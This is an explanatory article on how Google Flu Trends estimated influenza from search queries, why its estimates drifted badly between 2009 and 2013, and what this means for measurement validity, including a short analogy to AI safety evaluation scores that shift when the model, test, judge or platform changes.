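# Evaluation validity when the measuring platform itself keeps changing: Google Flu Trends and AI safety metrics

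## What was Google Flu Trends, and what must hold for such a measure to stay valid?

Google Flu Trends was a free web service that estimated the level of influenza in a population from people's Google searches. Google launched it in November 2008, extended it to more than two dozen countries, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. In the United States, it estimated the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes every week. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56%, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Copeland, Romano and colleagues reported both numbers in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the episode, and noted that Google had been using the same model since 2009.

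Google Flu Trends was built to match the CDC's number, but its estimate was more than double that, using a formula that had worked well in earlier winters. A fixed formula can fail this way if the relation between its input and what it estimates has changed.

### The official figure and its delay

Influenza-like illness (ILI) is a set of symptoms, not a diagnosis. When Google built its model, the CDC counted a patient as having ILI if they had a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat, and no known cause other than influenza. The counts come from ILINet, a voluntary network of clinics and doctors' offices. According to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, which describes the 2008–09 season, the network had about 2,400 providers and 16 million patient visits a year, with about 1,300 sites reporting in any one week. Each site reports how many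 patients it saw and how many of them had ILI.

The CDC then weights each state by its population, so that a state with many participating clinics does not count for more than its share of people. CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, a data guide from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the calculation for a region as:

weighted ILI = sum over states of (ILI percentage in the state × state population ÷ regional population)

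The CDC's weekly report covered visits from Sunday to Saturday. Providers had until the following Tuesday afternoon to send their counts, and the CDC published on Friday, when the visits were six to twelve days old. Late reports could still change the figure afterwards.

An epidemic can grow a good deal before official figures arrive. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues introduced Google's method in a 2009 *Nature* paper, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They argued that health officials who saw an early, sharp rise in one region could send extra vaccine there or alert the local media. Such officials need a nowcast, an estimate of the present level of something whose official figure arrives later. Google could count searches with a lag of about one day.

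### From fifty million queries to one number

Five of the paper's six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. They first used search logs from 2003 to 2008 to count how often people typed each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States, by week and by state. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" had separate counts. The team then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week. The result, called the query fraction, does not rise just because more people start using Google.

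The team then looked for queries that rose and fell with ILI, without using any medical knowledge. They fitted a separate model for each query in each of the CDC's nine regions, 450 million in all, to predict ILI from that query alone. Each region had 128 weeks of CDC data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The team fitted each model on 96 of those weeks and measured the correlation between its estimates and the CDC's figures for the other 32. They did this four times, holding out a different 32 weeks each time, which gave 36 correlations per query across the nine regions.

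A correlation, r, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two series follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Before averaging the 36 correlations, the team applied the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This stretches the scale near 1, so an increase in r from 0.95 to 0.99 raises z far more than an increase from 0.55 to 0.59. The team then ranked the queries by their average z. A query had to correlate well across nine regions to score highly, so a chance match was less likely than it would have been with a single region.

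To decide how many queries to keep, the team added together the search fractions of the top-ranked queries in sets of different sizes and checked each total against weeks left out of the fitting. The set of 45 fit best. The fit worsened sharply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added. That topic has its own winter season, as does "high school basketball", which was also in the top 100. How far chance matches of this kind also affected the chosen 45 was later disputed. None of the 45 was plainly unrelated to flu, but only four were terms for influenza itself. Eleven concerned complications of influenza, and these accounted for more than a third of the search volume in the set. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) gives the misspelling "pnumonia" as an example of that category.

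The final model has a single input:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI. Q is the sum of the 45 query fractions, which is the probability that a random search from the region is one of the 45. β0 is the intercept, β1 is the multiplicative coefficient, and ε is the error, the part of P that searches don't explain. The function logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and it keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. (The formula in Ginsberg and colleagues' *Nature* paper lacks the intercept; Google's own copy of the paper includes it.) The team estimated β0 and β1 from 1,152 past data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions, and used the same values for every region and state. After that, a new estimate required only the latest value of Q.

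Ginsberg and colleagues then tested the model on 42 weeks of data per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had not used in any earlier step. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, ranging from 0.92 to 0.99 across regions. The correlation with figures from the state of Utah, which also had not been used to fit the model, was 0.90. The team also ran preliminary versions live during the winter of 2007–08 and sent the results to the CDC each week. On 3 March 2008 the estimates indicated that ILI in the mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, and the CDC's data later confirmed it. This was more testing than many predictive models get, but it covered little more than the one winter immediately after the fitting period and could only test the model on search behaviour as it was then.

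### The assumption inside the formula

The constants β0 and β1 describe how searches were related to illness between 2003 and 2007. Anyone who applies them to a later year assumes that a given amount of illness still produces the same share of searches. The formula has no term for a change in that relation, so any such change distorts the estimate of illness.

Suppose, for illustration, that β1 equals 1, so the odds of the estimated ILI level rise in proportion to the odds of Q. An ILI level of 4.52% corresponds to odds of 0.047, and 10.56% to odds of 0.118, about two and a half times as high. Because Q is a small fraction, its odds are nearly equal to Q itself. If people typed the 45 queries two and a half times as often as they used to at the same level of illness, the formula would estimate 10.56% when the true level was 4.52%, even with no error in the calculation.

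Q, the flu-related share of all Google searches, can change for many reasons other than influenza. Healthy people may search because the news has frightened them. Sick people may choose different words, or the search page may suggest words to them. Dividing by all searches removes the effect of overall growth, but it also makes Q depend on everything else people look up. If people begin to use Google for many more purposes, Q falls even if just as many people have the flu.

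Ginsberg and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates in a pandemic, and that an event such as the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert. The model's estimates proved too low in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google rebuilt it. Cook and colleagues then stated the condition more generally, writing that they had expected the system to detect a new strain with familiar symptoms as long as people kept searching for similar terms. Google had already seen this condition fail on a small scale when the service launched. The *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries, and traffic on that query rose immediately, according to Copeland and colleagues. Google kept the list of queries confidential for this reason, which gave some protection against curious readers but not against changes in how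 the wider public searched.

### What the estimate stood for

Q is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. ILINet served as the ground truth, the independent and more trusted measurement used to check a proxy. Whether the proxy supports the conclusions people draw from it is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a measure captures what it is named after.

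Google Flu Trends tracked doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) very well from 2003 to 2008, but it was a noticeably weaker measure of flu itself, which its name suggests it measured. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared its estimates with ILINet, which records ILI visits, and with laboratory tests for the influenza virus. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with ILINet and 0.72 with the laboratory results. Part of the weakness came from Google's choice of ILI visits as the target, since ILINet's own correlation with the laboratory results was only 0.85. Other infections also cause fever and cough, and in the studies the paper cites, between 20% and 70% of the ILI patients tested during influenza season actually had influenza.

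The ground truth was not fixed either. ILINet's figure depends on how many sick people decide to see a doctor, as Cook and colleagues point out, and the network has changed. Around the time of the January 2013 error, CDC counted more than 2,700 providers and 30 million visits a year. CDC's current description, *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, gives about 4,000 providers reporting weekly and more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season. CDC also dropped the words "without a known cause other than influenza" from its definition of ILI starting in 2021–22, so a patient with fever, cough and a positive test for another virus now counts. ILINet is still a proxy for influenza, but it deserves more trust than search data because doctors examine the patients and CDC announces changes to its definition.

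### Correlation and calibration

Most of the evidence in favour of Google Flu Trends took the form of correlations, and a high correlation is compatible with being badly wrong about the level. Take five invented weeks:

| Week | True ILI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The correlation is exactly 1, since each estimate is twice the true value, and the estimate rises and falls in the right weeks. But it is poorly calibrated, meaning that the level it reports doesn't match the true level. A common gauge of calibration is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared weekly error. Here it is about 2.5 percentage points, more than the average true value of 2.3%. In 2008–09 the CDC's national baseline, the level above which ILI exceeded its usual off-season range, was 2.4%.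 In the invented series, the true figure is above that baseline for two weeks, while the estimate is above it for four.

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, made the same objection to the practice, then common in medicine, of using correlation to judge whether two methods agree. Skinfold calipers measure two thicknesses of fat because they pinch a fold of skin. Their readings have a correlation of 1.0 with the same readings halved, yet a doctor could not use the two interchangeably. Bland and Altman recommended looking instead at the differences between two methods, to see how far apart their readings are likely to be.

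The 0.97 correlation from the validation of Google Flu Trends is poor evidence that the estimates were at the right level, because it would have been the same had every estimate been twice as high. The regression did tie the estimates to the CDC's level over the years of fitting, so there is no reason to think they were off by such a factor in 2008. But the correlation is also a poor way to detect whether the level later slips. The CDC's baselines for 2008–09 ran from 1.5% in New England to 4.8% in the group of states around Texas, and Google used one pair of constants for all regions, so the estimates for a region could be at the wrong level all winter and still show an excellent correlation.

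How much this matters depends on how the measure is used. Copeland and colleagues wrote that Google judged the system mainly on whether it caught the start and peak of the season, and that the number of cases was generally a secondary concern. Correlation is a reasonable guide for judging timing. But they also described public health officials as an important audience who relied on predicted incidence when deciding how to stock and distribute vaccine, and its level matters a great deal for those decisions.

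### The same structure in AI safety scores

A safety score for an AI model is also a proxy. An evaluator might, for example, use the percentage of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses to estimate how safely it will behave in use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, treats such a test as a task and a scoring rule that together represent an abstract phenomenon such as safety. Only 53.4% of the papers reviewed offered evidence that the test captured its phenomenon. Producing the score requires a model, a test, a judge (the person or, often, second AI model that marks the answers) and a platform through which the evaluator reaches the model, commonly a company's servers. Each of the four can change while the name of the score stays the same. The company may update the model, the test's maintainers may correct or drop questions,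 a newer judge may replace an older one, and the servers may start to run the model in a compressed form. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of government bodies that deals mostly with tests of capability, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings with every result. It also cautions that faults and changes in how a provider runs a model can alter behaviour in ways "difficult to detect from aggregate results alone". If a refusal rate climbs from 90% to 95% between two tests, the model may have become safer, or the test, judge or platform may have changed, and the evaluator has no independent measure to check against like the CDC's count, which Google could compare with its estimates every Friday.

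## What happened to its estimates between 2008 and 2015?

Google published its US estimates from four successive models, all under the name Google Flu Trends. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) dates the three replacement models to 2009, August 2013 and August 2014. The original model missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The second followed the CDC's figures fairly well for two years, then overestimated flu for the next two, with its largest error in January 2013. The last two models were closer to the CDC's figures than the second had been.

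### The missed wave of spring 2009

In late April 2009, health officials detected a new H1N1 influenza virus in an outbreak in Queens, New York. Visits for ILI jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May, but Google's national estimates from May to August stayed below the level expected without an epidemic. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) calculated the excess illness in each data source. For each week of the spring wave, they estimated the percentage of visits that would have been for ILI without an epidemic, subtracted it from the observed percentage, and added up the differences. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, where the pandemic hit harder than any other epidemic of that decade, ILI reached 14.3% of emergency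 department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

The correlations reported for this period differ widely because the studies chose different weeks. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the original model's estimates and ILINet from 29 March to 2 August 2009, leaving out two weeks of very heavy media attention. Olson and colleagues started on 26 April, included those two weeks, and found an R² of 0.91. With only two series, R² is the square of the correlation, so their correlation was about 0.95. The model achieved this high correlation even though it registered 3% of the excess illness.

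Cook and colleagues also ran the original model through the larger autumn wave, after Google had stopped using it. The correlation recovered to 0.92, but the root mean square error grew to 2.3 percentage points, about four times its pre-pandemic level. They acknowledged that the model had underestimated the level of illness but concluded that both it and its replacement "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. Olson and colleagues objected that this conclusion relied on simple correlations, which often exceeded 0.90 even when the estimates were far too low or too high.

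### A rebuilt model under the same name

Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. Its engineers kept the basic method but added the first months of the pandemic to the fitting data and allowed less common queries to compete. The new model had about 160 queries and the old one about 40, and they shared only 11. Cook and colleagues grouped the queries by topic and gave each group's share of the model's total search volume:

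| Type of query | Example | Original model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza complication | "pnumonia" | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
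| Term for influenza | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

Searches about complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's volume, while searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the new model's. The 11 queries the models shared accounted for half of the new model's volume but only 11% of the old one's. The estimates published before and after the change that September therefore came from two largely different models.

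The new version did much better at first. In the autumn wave, its estimates peaked in the same week as the CDC's figures, at 7.1% compared with 7.7%, but accounted for only 74% of the wave's excess illness. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 for the 2009–10 season. In 2010–11, the R² was 0.95 and the estimates peaked two weeks late.

Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would keep updating its models annually to allow for further changes in behaviour. Google did not update the American model again until 2013. Copeland and colleagues explained that the 2009 version had performed "quite well" in the following years. But Stefansen, a Google engineer, wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014) that Google had retrained the original model once a year. That contradicts both Copeland and colleagues and the revision dates in Kandula and Shaman.

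### Two years of overestimates

From the summer of 2011, Google's estimates were nearly always too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that they exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time.

The 2011–12 flu season was mild. Olson and colleagues dated each season's onset to the first of a run of weeks in which ILI exceeded the upper limit of its expected range. The CDC's data crossed that limit in late February 2012. Google's estimates crossed it eight weeks earlier, at the turn of the year. In the week beginning 1 January, Google estimated ILI at 2.86%, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%.

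The next season began early and was moderately severe. Google's estimates again signalled the onset eight weeks too soon, in late September 2012 instead of late November. They also peaked three weeks late, as the weekly figures from Copeland and colleagues show:

| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Google's error as a share of the CDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | +30% |
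| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | +85% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | +133% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | +134% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | +123% |

Between the first of these weeks and the fourth, the CDC's figure fell by a quarter while Google's rose by a third. The estimates were wrong about timing, which Google cared about most, as well as level. Over the season to the end of March, they showed 2.68 times as much excess illness as the CDC's data. They made 2012–13 look like by far the most severe season in over a decade, although by the CDC's measure it was roughly comparable to 2003–04.

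The error also appeared in regional estimates and outside the United States. Keith Winstein, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, documented it in a set of slides from March 2013, *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends* (Winstein, 2013). He put Google's estimate for New England at 3.7 times the CDC's figure, and its estimate for France at 72% above that of the French network of reporting doctors.

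When a gap opened between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures, observers could not be sure at first which to believe. In WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013), published on 15 January, Winstein compared Google's 8.6% for the week of 30 December with the CDC's 4.3% and said it was too soon to tell whether Google was wrong or "just prescient". The CDC's figures might still rise to meet Google's. The 4.3% was also provisional, and late reports raised it to 4.65%. On 26 January, in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, Winstein charted the two series again and found a gap of 6.3 points for the week ending 19 January, which later CDC revisions reduced to 6.04. Revisions of that size were too small to close the gap, but it took several weeks of official data to rule out that Google was simply early.

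### Why the drift was hard to see

The model had been running high for well over a year before it made headlines. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, calculated the errors of Google's estimates for each season from early October to mid-May. They expressed them relative to a naive method that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. Converted back to ordinary units, their results are:

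| Season | Google's mean error (percentage points) | Google's mean error (share of CDC figure) | Correlation with CDC | Mean error of repeating last week's CDC figure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.33 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 2011–12 | 0.44 | 28% | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 2012–13 | 1.63 | 60% | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 2013–14 | 0.19 | 7.5% | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 2014–15 | 0.23 | 8.7% | 0.99 | 0.30 |

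From 2010–11 to 2011–12, the mean error rose by about a third in percentage points but nearly doubled as a share of the true level. There was so little flu in 2011–12 that even a large proportional error was small in percentage points.

Copeland and colleagues at Google plotted absolute error, the estimate minus the CDC's figure, and reported that it had never exceeded 1.13 percentage points before the 2012–13 season. That maximum, from the first week of January 2012, was less than a fifth of the 6.04-point error of January 2013. But Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the estimate for that week in 2012 was about 64% above the CDC's figure. The January 2013 estimate was 134% above, so the earlier error was about half as large in proportional terms.

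Proportional error measures drift better here, because extra searching at the same level of illness multiplies the estimate by roughly the same factor every week. That adds few points in a mild winter and many in a severe one. Even if the relation between searches and illness had not changed since the previous winter, an estimate 64% too high would have missed by 2.9 points in the week of 13 January 2013, nearly half the actual error. Proportional error can look alarming when there is so little flu that the error hardly matters, but the early onset signal of 2011–12 suggests that the error that winter did matter.

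Correlation gave little warning either. It fell to 0.83 in 2011–12, but correlations tend to fall in a mild season because there is less variation. The naive method's correlation also fell that winter, from 0.95 to 0.89. In 2012–13, by far the worst season for accuracy, Google's correlation rose again. Olson and colleagues, whose data for that season end in March, found an R² of 0.90 for the same weeks in which the estimates overstated excess illness by a factor of 2.68.

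Comparing the estimates across several seasons would have revealed more than checking each season separately. In each of the four seasons after September 2009, Olson and colleagues found a national R² of at least 0.88. When they pooled all the weeks of live use, it dropped to 0.73, compared with 0.94 for the period on which Google had built the model. A pooled R² can be lower than that of every season in it if the relation between Google's estimates and the CDC's data shifts from one season to the next. Google's estimate of excess illness went from 0.74 times the CDC's figure in autumn 2009 to 2.68 times in 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues wrote that Google evaluated the model after every season, and on correlation alone it would have passed each time.

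The original model's fit had also worsened in live use, from an R² of 0.91 to 0.64 nationally and from 0.89 to 0.03 for New York. But the rebuilt model fitted New York City's data better in live use (0.77) than in the years used to build it (0.51). Still, the national figures show how much a model's fit to the years used to build it can overstate its fit in live use.

### A history that did not match the live record

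The model's record was also hard to check because the past estimates on Google's website were not always the ones it had published at the time. When Google introduced the rebuilt model in September 2009, it replaced the old estimates with the new model's retrospective ones. The new model was fitted to data that included the spring wave, and its retrospective estimates captured 94% of the wave's excess illness nationally, compared with 3% for the live estimates. In his slides, Winstein noted that most of Google's public accuracy chart covered years used to fit the model, and that Google had removed the live estimates for 2008–09 and declined to share them. As he understood Google's position, the performance of old software was not very relevant to judging the current version. That position is reasonable for judging how well the current formula fits past data, but people deciding how far to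 trust next winter's estimates need the live record, because it is the only evidence of how such a model performs in conditions it was not fitted to.

Google's site later showed the 2008 model's results under the wrong name. Lazer and colleagues were trying to reconcile two of Google's files, which gave very different numbers for what was supposedly the same model. For 20 September 2009, the main file had an estimate of 4.254%, close to the CDC's 4.2158%, while a history file labelled as the 2009 model applied to earlier years had 1.458%. Using an old copy of Google's website in the Internet Archive, they eventually established that the history file contained the 2008 model's output. A researcher who trusted the label would have concluded that the 2009 model had badly underestimated the pandemic, when its estimate for that week was almost exactly right.

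They found a similar mismatch for the 2013 model and could not explain it. For 6 October 2013, Google's main file listed 1.405% and its history file listed 0.328%, while the CDC figure was about 1.27%. They tried to ask Google about the files without success, and the site's feedback form led to a notice that Google would not be able to reply.

The mislabelled figures also cast doubt on Google's claim that its largest error before the 2012–13 season was 1.13 points. In the week of 20 September 2009, when Google switched models, the original model's estimate was almost 2.8 points too low. Copeland and colleagues appear to have counted the rebuilt model's retrospective estimates for 2009 instead of the live ones.

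### The last two models and the closure

Google announced its second revision in October 2013. It applied the new model to estimates from 1 August onwards, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*. Google's accounts of the changes conflict. Copeland and colleagues described the improvements as a way to damp surges in searches caused by news coverage and a regression method that gave each query its own weight. Stefansen wrote a year later that the 2013–14 model was a retrained version "still using the original method".

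Whatever Google changed, the new model's estimates were about 12.4% lower on average than the old model's over the six weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had both. Google's estimates were still too high in 23 of the 31 weeks they examined, and its estimate of the season's peak was about 30% above the CDC's. The 7.5% mean error that Yang and colleagues calculated for 2013–14 looks much better because it averages the peak with many quiet weeks. Lazer and colleagues cautioned that one season was not enough to judge the revision. They also could not tell whether the new model captured the relation between searches and illness any better, or whether Google had just scaled all the estimates down.

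On 31 October 2014 Stefansen announced a third revision. Unlike the earlier models, it used new CDC figures during the season. It ran for one winter. Its mean error was 8.7%. Kandula and Shaman examined the whole country and the CDC's ten regions, and did not find it a marked improvement on its predecessors.

Kandula and Shaman nevertheless thought that Google Flu Trends had a worse reputation than it deserved. The CDC's first figure for a week also changes as late reports arrive, so they compared both that figure and Google's estimate with the final one. Leaving out 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figure, which is respectable for an estimate available about a week sooner. In 2012–13, it was about 33 times that of the CDC's first figure. Their defence holds for ordinary seasons, but a health official in the middle of a winter cannot know whether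 it will turn out to be ordinary.

Google ended the service on 20 August 2015 with a short notice, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*. The team wrote that it would stop maintaining its own website and instead supply search data directly to research groups, including Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC's influenza division, so that they could build their own models. It kept the past estimates public. Google did not link the decision to the accuracy of the estimates, but Kandula and Shaman suspected that the estimates' reputation for running too high had contributed to it.

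## Why did the estimates fail, and how strong is the evidence for each explanation?

Google Flu Trends failed in three ways. The original model missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. Its replacement overestimated flu in almost every week from August 2011, and its error rose sharply after Christmas 2012. Google's engineers blamed news coverage for the errors in the winter of 2012–13. Outside researchers pointed to changes in the search engine, to the way Google had built the model, and to epidemics unlike those in the data used to build it. Google had also not updated the American model for nearly four years. Each explanation fits some of the failures much better than others.

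### News coverage

Copeland and colleagues, writing for Google in 2013, concluded that many people had searched because the news worried them, not because they were ill. They called this a hypothesis, and later an assumption guiding their investigation. It was a reasonable starting point, since the flu season had begun early and was making headlines, and New York State declared a public health emergency on 12 January 2013. Google's error peaked in the week beginning 13 January, but it had been almost as large the week before.

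Google already used "spike detectors" to screen out short surges. They compared the latest counts for flu-related queries with the range expected from past variation and removed sharp increases from the model. The engineers had known since 2008 that surges caused by news usually last three to seven days. But in 2012–13 several flu-related queries stayed unusually high for the whole season, which the detectors did not account for.

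Flu Trends may itself have contributed to the surge in flu searches. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, points out that journalists used its record-breaking estimates in their stories, under headlines such as "The Google Flu Chart That's Blowing Everyone's Mind". Such stories could prompt healthy readers to search Google about flu, which would raise the next estimate. Duclos does not measure how many searches the stories caused.

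The published evidence for the link to news was a chart comparing the volume of flu coverage with the model's error. The chart did not persuade Lazer and colleagues. Its title gives the range as 2004 to 2013, but the line for news seems to begin only in 2010, so the chart omits news coverage of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Lazer and colleagues doubted that coverage in 2012–13 had exceeded coverage of those two episodes, when the 2009 model's estimates were fairly accurate. They also noted that the proportional errors were already large in 2011–12, well before the burst of coverage shown on the chart.

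The comparison with earlier scares is weaker than it looks because the model's good estimates for those periods are retrospective. Google built the 2009 model from data that included the winter of 2005–06 and the first months of the pandemic, as Cook and colleagues describe. It selected queries that matched the CDC's figures through both scares, which would tend to exclude any that had jumped with the headlines. The only big scare during the model's live use was the autumn wave of 2009, when its estimates were somewhat too low. That counts against the idea that heavy news coverage always inflates the estimates, but a great many people really were ill that autumn.

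The 2009 update may also have made the model more sensitive to news. Cook and colleagues report that 72% of the new model's queries contained the word "flu", compared with 14% of the old model's. These queries' share of search volume rose from 2% to 38%. Someone who has just read an alarming story about flu seems more likely to search for a phrase containing "flu" than for "pnumonia" or "amoxicillin". Copeland and colleagues said their paper would address whether the update had unforeseen side effects, but they did not answer that question.

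The objection about 2011–12 is much stronger. Headlines in January 2013 cannot explain why an estimate was 64% too high a year earlier, or why the model signalled the start of the 2012–13 season in late September, eight weeks too soon. But news coverage does fit the speed of the change that winter, when the proportional error more than quadrupled in three weeks. A cause that had been inflating the estimates steadily since 2011 would not produce such a sudden rise.

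### Changes to the search engine

Lazer's team had published a rival explanation in *Science* in March 2014. They argued that Google's engineers kept altering the search engine, which changed what people searched for. If the results page suggests a search that is on the model's list of queries and a user clicks on it, the estimate goes up although nobody else has fallen ill. The team called this a "blue team" effect, meaning one that a platform's owner causes while pursuing its own business, in Google's case by making results more useful and selling more advertising.

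They singled out two changes. They wrote that in June 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, so people who looked up the flu would see suggestions about treatments. In February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which might lead them to look up how to tell flu from a cold.

Google's own announcements support this only in part. Provine (2011), in *Organizing lists of related searches*, introduced the June 2011 change. A search for "greek philosophers" would now show a collection of links to Plato, Aristotle and others, and a search for an artist would show famous paintings. Provine mentions neither flu nor treatments. The artist and film lists initially appeared only in English, so they probably did not cause the large overestimate that Winstein found for France, unless Google later extended them. Mukherjee and Westall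 (2008), in *Fresher related search suggestions*, had already written that Google often suggested searches, so the data behind the 2009 model probably included searches that Google had prompted.

The February 2012 change fits the proposed mechanism better. Zeiger (2012), in *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, explained that a search for a symptom would now often bring up a list of related conditions, which the user could click to refine the search. Searches for specific symptoms had made up 39% of the 2009 model's volume, so this feature could have reached many of the people whose searches the model counted. Two weeks later, Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) for February reported wider coverage of related searches in general. But the estimates had been running high since the previous August, so the February change came too late to have started the problem.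 The earlier change came soon enough but had no evident connection with flu.

It is unclear whether listing conditions would increase the number of searches. According to Zeiger, people who looked up a symptom often went on to look up a condition anyway. Search Engine Land's *Google connecting the dots between symptoms and conditions* (2012) described the feature as reducing two or three steps to one, which could mean fewer searches. It is also unclear whether searches would have increased after a change that Google made on 30 November 2012, a few weeks before the largest errors. Brown's *Look up medications more quickly and easily on Google* (2012) announced that the results page would show key facts about medicines, including side effects and related medications. The names of related medicines may prompt further searches, but having an answer on the page makes some searches unnecessary.

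The team's statistical evidence came from Google Correlate, a public tool that found the searches whose volume most closely followed a given series of numbers over time. They compared the searches that matched the Flu Trends estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. Suggested searches could have produced this pattern, but people frightened by the news would probably look up the same things, so the finding does little to favour either explanation. The tool also had only national data, whereas Google had chosen its queries by region, and it returned none of Google's published sample queries.

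Another difficulty with treatments as an explanation is that remedies for colds and flu made up only 4% of the 2009 model's search volume, and antibiotics made up none. If the odds of the estimated ILI level rise in proportion to search volume, as in the earlier illustration, the January 2013 estimate required about two and a half times the normal volume (odds of 0.118 instead of 0.047). The extra volume was then about one and a half times the normal total. For remedies alone to supply it, searches for them would have had to reach about 38 times their usual level. Remedies could have contributed more if Google had classed some queries about treating flu under another heading, but checking this would require the secret list of queries.

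To show how often the search engine changed, the team pointed out that Google had reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) for those months lists them, and none concerns health. Many deal with sports results, the weather or the calculator. The most relevant are one that led to "more diverse search refinements" and four to autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a query as the user types. The list is good evidence that the platform was always changing, but it doesn't connect any change to flu searches.

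Lazer used the phrase "likely culprit" in a summary of the *Science* article, but was more cautious in an email quoted in News Sniffer's *Google Flu Trends is no longer good at predicting flu, scientists find*. Lazer wrote that Google had changed how it presented health information and that this had probably led to more searches for flu cures, but added, "we don't know that for sure." Lazer also noted that people's use of a tool changes even when its engineers don't change the tool. If people had just started taking more of their health questions to Google, that could have produced the same steady overestimate.

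### Fifty million queries and four winters

The *Science* article also criticised "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that very large data sets can replace traditional data collection and analysis instead of supplementing them. Google had searched through 50 million queries for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some will match by luck, and there is no reason to expect a lucky match to continue, a problem known as overfitting. The 1,152 points were also less informative than the same number of independent observations, because they covered the same four winters in nine regions. Any query that people type more often each winter had a good chance of matching fairly well across the whole set.

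In Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer called the original model "part flu detector, and part winter detector". His team took it as a warning that "high school basketball" had been among the best matches, and criticised Google for throwing out such queries ad hoc. That criticism seems unfair for the original model, since the automatic cut-off at 45 queries had already excluded "high school basketball". Human judgment seems to have played a larger part in the rebuilt model. Olson and colleagues describe the selection of its additional queries as "a qualitative decision process", and Santillana (2014) objected that Google had excluded queries from it based on opinion, without empirical evidence.

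The model's failure to detect the spring 2009 wave supports the idea that it was a winter detector. Searches about complications and their symptoms, antibiotics, and related diseases such as strep throat made up 76% of the original model's volume. These searches had risen and fallen with flu over several winters, but they were not about flu itself. Cook and colleagues looked at individual queries during the pandemic and found that "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely. "Symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", which had previously tracked them just as well, gave estimates that were clearly too low.

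Overfitting explains the overestimates less well. A model built on search terms that matched flu data by chance should do badly as soon as it goes live, but the 2009 model did well for two winters. There is also no obvious reason why chance matches would make the model overestimate flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. A model that partly tracked winter rather than flu would overestimate flu in a mild flu season such as 2011–12, but the run of high estimates also included the summers of 2012 and 2013.

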